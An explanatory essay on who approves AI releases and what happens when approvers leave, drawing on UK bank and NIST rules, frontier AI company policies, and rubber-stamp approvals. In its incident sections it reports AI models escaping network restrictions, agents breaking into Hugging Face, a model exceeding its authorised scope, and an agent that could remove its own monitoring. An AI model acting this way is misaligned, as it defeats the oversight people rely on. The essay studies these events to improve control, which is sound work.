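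Under the FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, a firm must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a new senior manager has the information she could reasonably expect to need when she starts. The same duty applies when an existing manager takes on new responsibilities. The material should cover unresolved or possible breaches of the rules and any regulators' concerns that the firm hasn't yet dealt with.

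The FCA also wants the material to include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures", and to identify which problems the new manager should deal with first. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for AI approvals. Ines can find the March test results in the company's files, but she can't learn there that Ruth thought the testers had given up too early, or that the team had already promised the same fix twice.

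When one person takes over from another, the firm should take reasonable steps to get the predecessor to pass on what she knows. She could write her successor a *handover certificate*, but the FCA accepts that asking for one will sometimes be impractical. It would have been impractical with Ruth, who resigned and left on the same afternoon. Someone who is seriously ill can't write one, and someone the company has just dismissed may not want to.

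The best way to preserve an approver's doubts is to record them when she makes the decision. If she writes three sentences about what worries her and what would change her mind, she has done much of the handover in advance. Company lawyers may dislike this, because a written doubt would look bad in court if it proved justified. But without that record, her successor has to rediscover the problem, possibly through an accident.

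British managers also have a personal reason to hand over their work properly. *Action against approved persons senior managers*, a broker's compliance manual, lists the factors a regulator considers when judging whether a manager took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. One is whether she tried to ensure an orderly transition when somebody replaced her. The list doesn't show how much weight this factor carries in real cases, but a manager who leaves without any handover would be taking a risk.

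### Answering for decisions after leaving

A manager who leaves a British bank remains accountable for what she did there. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the regulator can discipline a senior manager if she broke the conduct rules, was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach of a requirement, or failed in her *duty of responsibility*. She fails in that duty if the firm broke a requirement in an area she was responsible for and she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it.

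All of this depends on the post she held at the time of the breach, so resigning the next day makes no difference. According to Lewis Silkin's *Tribunal upholds ban and fines for corrupt and dishonest adviser* (2026), the FCA now has six years to start proceedings, up from two, counted from the first day it knew of the misconduct. The case behind the article, the Upper Tribunal's *Darren Antony Reynolds v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), concerned a financial adviser, but the same section of the law covers senior managers. A manager who left eight years ago could therefore still face proceedings over misconduct the FCA discovered last year.

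Her successor may also be liable. The duty of responsibility covers continuing breaches too, so a new manager who inherits one can fail in her own duty if she doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it. The manager who gave a bad approval and the successor who left it in force may then both have to answer for it. That's fair as long as the successor had enough time and information to notice the problem, which is another reason to take the handover seriously.

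The duty of responsibility applies only to approved senior managers, so it does not cover a stand-in whom no regulator has approved. The 2026 reform narrows this gap by applying the senior managers' conduct rules to her. Her firm must report any breach of those rules as soon as practicable, instead of waiting for an annual return.

A manager's next employer can also learn about her record. Financial firms must get references from previous employers before they fill certain posts, and the reforms added guidance on what a reference should include when someone leaves during an investigation into their conduct. Some respondents worried that firms would pass on unproven allegations. The FCA left firms to judge each case on its facts.

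The wording of the duty suggests that a bank can't escape it by handing decisions to an AI system, because the duty falls on whoever manages the activity. If a model refused loans unlawfully, the head of lending would still have to answer for the steps she took to prevent it. It is harder to say which steps are reasonable when nobody at the bank can fully explain the model's decisions.

An AI company outside the financial sector can't give itself powers like these. But it could use an approver's contract to require her to answer an investigator's questions about her decisions for some years after she leaves. It would have to keep the evidence she relied on for at least as long, since a former employee can hardly explain a decision from memory.

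### Signing for a predecessor's decisions

Under the British regime, a manager's decisions remain in force after she leaves, and her successor doesn't have to approve them again. The successor has an incentive to look for problems because she may be liable if a breach continues. US government computer security handles this more directly.

US federal agencies use NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2*, published in December 2018, to manage the risks of their computer systems, and other organisations can adopt it. A senior official, the *authorising official*, decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable, and her authorisation is a standing approval. She must make this decision before the system goes into operation, according to ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, a copy of the related security requirement.

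When a new person takes over as authorising official, she reviews the current authorisation, the evidence behind it and any monitoring results since. If she is willing to accept the risk they describe, she signs a new authorisation document, which formally transfers responsibility and accountability for the system to her.

If the new approver isn't willing to accept the risk, she can either start a fresh authorisation process or set new terms for keeping the system running under the old authorisation. She can't use those terms to extend the original end date, so she can't put off the full review by adding another condition each year.

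Under this rule, Ines would have to read Ruth's approval of the March model, the test results and any incident reports since then. She would see that the developers had missed the autumn deadline for fixing the safeguards. She might then let existing customers keep using the model but admit no new ones until the fix was ready. If she signed without conditions, she could no longer say the approval had nothing to do with her. Ruth would still have to explain why she approved the model in March, because Ines's signature would cover only the decision to keep it running.

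If approvals simply carry over, nobody has to make that decision. This is convenient and usually harmless when the approval is sound. But a conditional approval can become unconditional because the only person who remembered the condition has left. The problem is worse if no role at the company has the power to withdraw an approval, a gap that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found in AI companies' public documents. Ines could then read the whole file, conclude that the model was dangerous and have no authority to withdraw its approval.

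NIST's rule has a weakness too, because the new official must make a judgement when she knows least about the system. Refusing approval may also mean switching off a system people depend on, whereas refusing a new release only makes them wait. A new official with forty systems to review in her first month may well rubber-stamp all of them. She needs time to read the files, and someone other than the system's owner to help her understand them.

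### What happens when responsible people keep changing

British government projects show what can go wrong when the person in charge changes often. Each major project has a *senior responsible owner*, a named official who answers for its delivery. Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026) sets out the rules for new appointments from April 2026. These owners are personally accountable to Parliament for their decisions. The government publishes their appointment letters, so their names are public, as in banking.

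In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how long these owners had stayed in post on major defence programmes. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), the ministry's written answer, gives the average for each financial year. It rose from six months in 2015/16 to 2.1 years in 2024/25, but not steadily. It reached 1.8 years in 2018/19 and fell back to 1.3 a year later.

Pollard, a defence minister, warns that the average changes as programmes join and leave the government's list of major projects. It can fall even if nobody has quit, because a new programme may add an owner on her first day and a finished one may remove an owner who had served for six years. The figures in the answer are for "time served in post". If that means time served so far, complete tenures are longer than these figures. The very low starting figure could reflect when the ministry began counting.

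Official bodies have long complained about this turnover. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that high turnover among senior leaders was still undermining accountability for major projects, in a portfolio then worth £511 billion (Civil Service World, *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government*). The opening remarks of a committee hearing published by UK Parliament list the turnover of project owners, poor planning and a lack of skills among the causes of past problems. Slides from the National Audit Office (2022) include turnover among the internal challenges for programmes that need a *reset*, a fundamental change of plan.

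None of this shows that turnover makes projects fail. An owner may leave because her project is in trouble, or ministers may replace her for that reason. Longer projects also have more time to lose their owners and to go wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the later progress of projects whose owners left for unrelated reasons, such as retirement, with that of similar projects whose owners stayed. The auditors and the committee made no such comparison, though their experienced judgement deserves some weight.

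The narrower claim about accountability needs much less evidence. If a project takes ten years and each owner stays for two and a half, Parliament may be questioning the fourth owner about a budget that the first one approved. The fourth owner may be excellent at her job and still be unable to explain that budget. A published appointment letter helps Parliament find the first owner, but it doesn't record the reasons for approving the budget.

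### Which approvals need a second look

The obvious objection to NIST's rule is that it takes too much work. An approver at a busy AI company might leave hundreds of standing approvals. Repeating the work behind each one would leave her successor no time for new proposals, and tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't.

People may also change their behaviour to avoid the work of re-approval. A 2009 comment on a draft of NIST's guidelines, preserved in *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009) by the software security organisation OWASP, argues that if too many technical changes trigger a new authorisation, agencies may put off valuable upgrades or decide that no change is ever significant enough to count. Similarly, a company that had to re-approve everything after a departure might keep an absent approver's name on the role for as long as it could.

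But not every approval needs the same treatment. What matters most is how much harm it could do and how old the evidence behind it is. A company could use a rule like this one whenever an approver leaves:

| | Somebody last examined the evidence within the past year | The evidence is older than that |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor or easily reversed** | The approval carries over until its normal end date | The approval ends after 30 days unless its users ask to renew it |
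| **Could cause serious harm** | The successor reads the file and accepts it, adds conditions or withdraws it within 30 days | The successor orders new tests and makes a fresh decision |

The one-year and 30-day limits are only examples, and a company whose models change every few months should probably replace the one-year limit with a shorter one. An approval's age matters because the approval was based on what people knew at the time. Since then, customers may have found new uses for the model, and attackers may have found new ways around its safeguards.

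Suppose Ruth leaves behind 200 standing approvals. Of these, 180 are minor and 20 could cause serious harm, and five of those 20 rest on old evidence. Reading a file takes two hours, and a full review takes two working days. Ines would need 400 working days to review everything in full, which is impractical. Under the rule, she would spend about four days reading 15 files and another ten on the five full reviews. She would also have to handle requests to renew old minor approvals, but most should be quick.

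Fourteen days is still a lot of time, and Ines will be under pressure not to spend it. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what happens if she misses the deadline. If the serious approvals continue, she can accept all of them by doing nothing. If they all end at once, customers may lose a service overnight because one person was ill. A compromise would be to freeze each model at its current use, with no new customers or capabilities, until she decides.

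A departing approver's successor shouldn't be able to reset the age of an approval just by signing it. Otherwise, three approvers in quick succession could each rely on the previous signature, and the evidence would get older while the approval still looked recent. The log should record the date somebody last examined the evidence separately from the date somebody last signed.

The reason Ruth left can matter more than the stakes or age of her approvals. If she retired after years of careful work, Ines can reasonably rely on most of them. If she resigned because the chief executive kept overruling her, her recent approvals may include some she never wanted to give, and Ines should review those first. The same applies if the company dismissed Ruth for approving proposals without reading them, but then even the 180 minor approvals need at least a sample check, because nobody really examined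 them the first time.

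## Who approves at frontier AI companies, and what happens when they leave

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has an approval post much like the one Ruth held, and decides together with the chief executive whether the risks of the company's models are acceptable. At OpenAI, one group makes recommendations, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees them. Both companies have published a good deal about who may approve, but much less about how these people have used their powers.

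### Two approvers at Anthropic

The current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. They centre on the Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any release or development plans that follow from it.

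Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but decides to go ahead largely because its competitors' models pose that risk anyway. The extra check is sensible because a company in a race can nearly always use a competitor to justify going ahead.

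But somebody has to judge whether the comparison with competitors played a large enough part to require the board's involvement. The RSO's listed duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the RSO may decide whether the RSO's own approval is enough.

The same person also reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. But the board must approve any change to the policy, and staff can take a complaint about the RSO to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were good, so rubber-stamped decisions would pass if the procedures were followed.

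Neither the approval procedure nor the governance rules provide for a deputy. Anthropic promises to maintain the RSO position, but it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and lists no expertise the holder must have. It also doesn't explain what happens if the two approvers disagree. Presumably, either can block a plan by refusing to approve it. If so, the RSO's resignation could leave the chief executive as the only approver just when the company most wants a release.

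The policy deals better with standing approvals, perhaps by accident. Each Risk Report must cover every model publicly available at the time, so a new RSO would have to sign an assessment of her predecessor's releases within about six months. This is a slower version of NIST's rule for new authorising officials. The report must also discuss whether certain past decisions to use a risky model inside the company still seem reasonable.

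In April 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Anthropic now has such governance, but it can publish its analysis of a model after the model is already in use. The company has 30 days to publish once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

Anthropic promises to publish its conclusions and its reasons, including why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It may redact the public version but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The board and the Trust also receive the internal feedback, so they can see which objections the two approvers overrode.

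Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and important information has been redacted from it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, describes the first condition as a very high bar, but Anthropic may soon reach it. A model can qualify by dramatically accelerating AI progress through automated research, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the company has said it may soon meet its own definition of this. The Trust can also request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. It has had these powers only since April, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

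### Recommendation and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, according to a passage of the Preparedness Framework reprinted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Threat models are accounts of how an AI system could cause severe harm, and OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on them. The group can't block a release, but approving threat models lets it help decide which AI models count as dangerous.

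| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who prepares the case** | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the RSO | OpenAI Leadership |
| **Who oversees them** | The board and the Trust, which must approve only if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

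The OpenAI column comes from the April 2025 framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten version by late November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, is the best clue to what the new rules may look like. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. Requiring a review before internal use is an improvement.

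The post is vaguer about who approves. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" could mean that the group sees only some of them. Under the older framework, the group routinely made recommendations on safeguards. If the new wording reflects the rewritten rules, the group's role has shrunk, but the blog post could also just be loosely worded.

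Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.0 when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared in December 2025, also starts from capability thresholds. These thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The framework includes conditions for halting both deployment and development, which only some of the twelve policies have.

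All twelve companies have something on accountability, but the comparison counts any intention to set up internal or external oversight. A company could therefore qualify without giving anyone the power to refuse a release, so this is weak evidence about who approves releases.

### How the posts have changed hands

In October 2024, Anthropic's RSO post passed from one co-founder, chief technology officer Sam McCandlish, to another, chief science officer Jared Kaplan. The handover was easier than Ruth's because McCandlish was still a senior executive there and Kaplan could ask him about earlier decisions. Anthropic announced the change, so outsiders can work out who held the post before and after that date. The July 2026 policy describes the post without naming its holder.

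Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy at the same time. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months. The lapses were small and presumably happened while McCandlish held the post. Few other published documents let a reader work out who held such a post when a lapse happened.

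Both men also held senior technical roles at the company that builds the models. This strains the separation of duties, since a chief science officer may be approving work he helped to direct. But a co-founder can refuse the chief executive with much less fear for his career than a compliance officer could. It would be reasonable to prefer the co-founder for that reason, but his independence comes from his standing in the company, which the next person in the role may not have.

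OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the team's most recent head was Dylan Scandinaro, formerly of Anthropic. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team in July and divided its work among other teams. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI that can improve itself.

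OpenAI disputes this, as Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) noted in an update the next day. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and describing research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, and the dispute is mostly about whether that still counts as one team. The spokesperson's statement mentions no head of preparedness. OpenAI may have left the post vacant, abolished it or folded it into Jain's job. A vacant post still has duties, so somebody can list the ones nobody is doing. If OpenAI abolished the post, each duty had to be reassigned, and outsiders would need something like a British bank's responsibilities map to check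 that this happened.

The head of preparedness never approved releases, so OpenAI could keep releasing models without one. But the evidence behind release decisions may have suffered. Somebody has to notice, for example, that a model's skill at hacking makes its ability to improve itself more dangerous. That was a natural job for the head of a single team, though Jain can also do it if she has the time.

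She took charge during a wave of departures. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam among those who had recently left. It doesn't say whether any of them sat on the Safety Advisory Group. If one did, the group lost some of its institutional knowledge the same summer it had to assess Astra.

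When an approver leaves, an AI company has little time to find a replacement before the next major release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. If releases came at regular intervals and an approver left at a random moment, a stand-in who served for 12 weeks (84 days), as at a British bank, would have about a 76% chance of facing a major release. An AI company should therefore choose a deputy who can make serious decisions, because she will probably have to.

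### What the law asks for

Many frontier developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. As Gomez and colleagues describe its eighth commitment, a signatory must define, allocate and document the roles responsible for assessing whether its risk management works. The results go to the board or an equivalent body, which has to oversee the risk. The company can choose the structure, and could give the assessment to an internal audit team or an outside firm.

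This is a duty to check the system, not to appoint someone to approve it. It also seems looser than the rule for organisations that use high-risk AI, which will have to assign oversight to natural persons. A benefits office might therefore have to be more specific about its human overseer than the company that built the underlying model.

California's SB 53 puts its main duty on the company. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the framework gives a particular post the power to approve releases, the duty to comply could matter a lot, because the company can't simply skip that approval when it is in a hurry.

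The best-known documents may not be the ones that the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI similarly presents the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach and has a separate document for legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's two documents overlap, but they may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal document is the better starting point for finding out which approver a court could insist on.

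Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a short secondary summary, gives some idea of who is responsible under the framework. One OpenAI company handles the European duties and another the Californian ones. The people who can propose changes include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Because these are legal entities and posts, the framework needs editing when a post changes but not every time somebody resigns. It isn't obvious that the "head of safety systems" is the same post as Jain's "head of safety".

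New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Pistillo and colleagues group it with California's law as requiring frameworks, transparency reports and safety protocols. A written protocol can name an approver, but having to write one doesn't by itself ensure that the approver is competent or free to refuse. Pistillo and colleagues also find that existing laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents.

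The British regime for banks is much stricter, but copying it now would be difficult because few regulators would know how to judge a candidate for RSO. A cheaper first step would be to audit who holds which powers. Gomez and colleagues argue that audits of decision rights and escalation routes cost little and barely slow releases.

They also expect such audits to stay accurate for a long time because governance structures change infrequently. That looked more plausible when they published in December 2025 than it does now. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but the first was a complete rewrite and another gave the Trust new powers. An audit from January would have been out of date by March. It would make more sense to repeat the audit after every rewrite or senior departure than once a year.

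### Refusals that became public

The clearest public refusal concerns GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back, and gave this as an example of what it does "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

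This is good evidence that OpenAI can give up a planned release for safety reasons, but weaker evidence about the approval gate. OpenAI wrote "we", which could mean that the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and Leadership agreed, or that the team responsible saw the test results and withdrew the model before anyone had to refuse it. Either would protect the public equally well, but only a refusal would show that the approver was doing her job. Needing more time also suggests a postponement, so a later version may still be released.

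OpenAI also interrupted work in progress. In August it said it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model that preceded GPT-6.1 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any Astra activity that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

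As the first section noted, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found nobody on the public record with the power to pause a model. Given these pauses, somebody at OpenAI evidently has that power or can get it quickly. The public record still doesn't show which post holds it, which matters because a successor can only inherit a power that belongs to a post.

One of Anthropic's most informative published decisions was its February 2026 determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. A new RSO could learn more from that admission than from an unexplained refusal, because it shows where the next decision is likely to be hard. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

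Outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate from any of this. If a company releases eight models in a year and holds back one, and those were the only proposals, it rejected 11% of them. If staff also asked to deploy 41 models internally and got permission every time, the rate falls to 2%. Outsiders don't know how many requests staff made, or how many they withdrew or improved before anyone could refuse them. The company can also choose, to some extent, which refusals to announce. Even a complete list of refusals would be too short to give a reliable percentage.

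### Three minutes to begin a review, two and a half hours to stop

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert, a person took another three to begin a review, and OpenAI then took two and a half hours to stop the run. About 89% of the total, which was up to 168 minutes, passed after the person had started the review.

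Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* treats the quick alert as a success because it let the team investigate during the run. That was better than finding out a week later. But the model kept running while the team investigated, so the speed of the first 18 minutes is weak evidence that people had the situation under control.

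Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack that a reviewer should either quickly dismiss an alert as a false alarm or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. The September stop took five times as long, although this expectation may not apply to training runs.

To judge the delay, we need to know whether the person who opened the alert had the authority to stop the run. If she did, it matters when she decided to use it and whether she considered stopping earlier. If she didn't, it matters who did, how long it took to reach that person, and whether there was a deputy. The date was a Sunday, so it is reasonable to ask who was covering, though there is no public evidence that the day made any difference. It would also help to know when somebody gave the order to stop, because deciding to stop a large run and stopping it may take quite different amounts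 of time.

That last distinction affects how much OpenAI's remedy helps. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It works through the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own off switch. This would be a large improvement if the order came early in September and took hours to carry out, but it would have saved very little time if most of the delay was in reaching a decision.

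OpenAI's test of its new monitoring has the same gap. Business Today reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the improved system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is plenty of time if the person alerted has the power to stop the agents, but if not, the outcome depends on whether that person can reach someone who does.

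A company could settle most of this by logging more about each incident. Besides the times of the alert and the first review, the log would need to show when someone ordered the stop and when the model stopped. It would also need the name and role of whoever gave the order, and of anyone who declined a request to stop the run. An outside investigator could then tell a technical delay from a gap in authority, which the three published times don't allow.

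### Decisions reserved for people

All of these arrangements assume that a human will keep making the decision. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies haven't said which consequential decisions they will reserve for humans, however capable their AI agents become.

Anthropic's policy implies that the RSO is a person, since it calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" and nobody would normally describe an AI agent that way. But this only describes who decides now. The policy has changed repeatedly this year, and the chief executive and the RSO can propose another change at any time, subject to the board's approval. A promise to reserve a decision for people would need to be harder to change than that, or at least require the company to announce any change well before it took effect.

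The list would also have to include decisions that don't look like approvals. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a classification of AI research tasks by the research organisation Epoch AI covers choices such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but leaves out whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. An AI agent that could make that decision could remove the system monitoring it and then release something without permission.

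One proposal is for companies to publish a list of the decisions they reserve for humans and describe any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. These descriptions would be especially valuable because a list alone would show only what the company intended. Providing them would also force the company to keep records that show who or what made each decision.

Stopping a model probably shouldn't be on the list, or at least not in the same way. In September, a person took three minutes to begin her review, and a monitor with the power to halt the run could have acted sooner. A mistaken stop usually wastes time and money, whereas a late one may let a model do something irreversible. But an AI system that can halt any run could also use that power to obstruct safety research. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately on the alerts that AI agents resolve without human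 review.

Restarting is different because it is an approval. According to IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Before work resumed, somebody had to decide that the new safeguards were good enough. That decision probably carried as much risk as many public releases, and it belongs on any list of decisions a company reserves for people.

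## What makes an approval a rubber stamp

Whoever approved OpenAI's restart may have studied the new safeguards for days or signed after a minute. Outsiders can't tell which, because they saw only that work resumed after 11 days.

An approval is a rubber stamp if the approver would have accepted the proposal even if it had been flawed. This can be true even when the proposal is sound. The test is *counterfactual* because it concerns what she would have done in circumstances that didn't arise.

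No approver catches everything, so the test should count only flaws that the gate exists to catch and that a competent person could have found with the evidence available. A reviewer who checks a model's defences against hackers hasn't rubber-stamped it if she misses an attack nobody had invented yet. The answer is also rarely a simple yes or no. An approver might catch seven flaws in ten, and whether that is good enough depends on how much damage the other three could do.

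*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) starts from a similar premise, that people have meaningful control over a system only if they have some causal responsibility for the outcome. It proposes a way to measure how much people contribute to the results of automated systems.

### Four approvers

Imagine four approvers who each receive 30 proposals. Anna reads all of hers and approves them all because they are sound. None of her approvals is a rubber stamp, because if any proposal had contained a serious flaw, she would have found it and refused. Somebody who saw only her record might still suspect her of approving everything without checking.

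Ben also receives 30 sound proposals and approves them all without opening any. These approvals are rubber stamps because he would have approved a flawed proposal just as quickly. His record is identical to Anna's and nobody has been harmed, so his company may not notice the difference until the quality of the proposals drops.

Carla refuses a third of her proposals at random. Her ten refusals make her look like the strictest of the four approvers, which is one reason to be wary of judging approvers by their rejection rates. If three of her 30 proposals are flawed, she refuses one of them on average, along with nine of the 27 sound ones. She is just as likely to refuse a sound proposal as a flawed one, so stopping a third of the flawed proposals does not make her even a partial check.

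The test therefore has to compare two probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that an approver refuses a flawed proposal, and *f* the chance that she refuses a sound one. Her decisions are a check only if *d* is greater than *f*. For Anna, *d* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0. For Ben both are 0, and for Carla both are 1/3. Carla may well do more damage than Ben, because she blocks a third of the sound proposals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, counts the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those of the AI system.

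David reads his proposals, finds a serious flaw in one and says so. His manager replies that the release is going ahead and only needs David's signature, so David signs. This approval is a rubber stamp by the counterfactual test, although David was as careful as Anna. The term describes how much the approval affected the decision, and the fault may lie with whoever set up the approval gate.

David may still be useful as an adviser if his warning reaches someone who can refuse approval. He would also have some power if he could withhold his signature and force his manager to overrule him in writing. The manager would then have to make the decision himself, knowing about the flaw.

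### What a real check needs

An approval is a real check only if a flaw in the proposal can lead to a refusal. The approver needs enough information to reveal the flaw, enough time to find it and enough competence to recognise it. She also has to be willing to refuse. That is harder if she helped write the proposal or works for the person who did, so she needs to be independent of the proposer. It is also harder if she would lose a bonus or a promotion by refusing. Finally, she needs the power to make her refusal binding.

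Small weaknesses at each stage compound. Suppose the flaw is visible in her file 90% of the time, and she has time to reach it in 80% of those cases. She recognises 80% of the flaws she reaches and is willing to refuse because of 90% of those, and 95% of her refusals stand. She then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 49%, of flawed proposals, even though each stage works at least 80% of the time. If any of these rates is zero, as the last was for David, the approver stops no flawed proposals.

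A check is impossible without the power to refuse, but some of the other conditions are less strict. A brave approver may refuse even though it damages her career, and an honest one may refuse a friend, but it would be foolish to design a gate that depends on bravery. Even all six conditions together aren't enough, since an approver can meet them all and still not bother to read, as Ben may have done.

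A conscientious person can still be a rubber stamp. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* points out that people sometimes have to decide entirely on the basis of automated input that they can't evaluate independently. An approver who can't tell a good test from a bad one hasn't checked a test report, even after spending a whole day on it.

### When a lighter review is reasonable

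An approver can have good reasons for not examining a proposal closely. For example, a reviewer may have properly examined all 400 code changes an engineer has submitted, none of which had a serious flaw. If the engineer keeps working in the same way, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 130 of the engineer's changes are seriously flawed, so it seems reasonable to skim the next one.

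Taken alone, that approval is hardly a check, because she might well miss a flaw. But her trust rests on evidence, and she would withdraw it if the evidence changed. The counterfactual question is then whether she would have noticed if the proposer had become careless. She probably would if she still examined some of his changes in full. Ben has no such evidence about his proposers. They happen to be reliable, but he would have treated unreliable ones the same way.

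Trust of this kind doesn't transfer easily. A good record on small code changes is little help in deciding whether to release a model. That record may not even apply to the next version of the same AI agent. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, notes that a system that passes inspection one day may behave dangerously the next, after an update.

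Some proposals also matter too little to justify a full review. If one in 500 is flawed and each flaw costs £200 to fix, a review saves at most 40p on average, so it isn't worth £10 of staff time. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise expects approval thresholds for AI agents that handle personal data to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

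A deliberately light review differs from a rubber stamp because someone with the authority to choose it did so openly, and colleagues know how little it covers. A rubber stamp misleads them, and the security team may skip a test because it believes the approver has already looked at the results.

A careful review can also reach the wrong answer. If Anna catches 90% of flaws and one she misses causes an accident, an investigator who works back from the accident will be tempted to say that she never looked. A fair investigator would judge her review by what it would have caught across the range of flaws she could have known about. Anna can show this much more easily if she kept notes of what she checked.

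### Why approvers stop checking

The simplest cause is volume. A caseworker with 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can review 24 cases properly and approve the other 36 without review, or give all 60 less attention than they need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human review of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, one that degrades into rubber-stamping as throughput rises.

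Reviewers under this kind of pressure may hand the job to AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, relays a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune plausibly blames the volume of work, but people also take shortcuts when they have plenty of time.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. This tendency can grow stronger as the machine improves. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that systems that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When one of these systems later gave bad guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors.

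A reviewer who has agreed with a system 500 times may be poorly prepared for when it is wrong. Explanations of the system's answers don't necessarily help. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and users have a good reason to scrutinise the answer.

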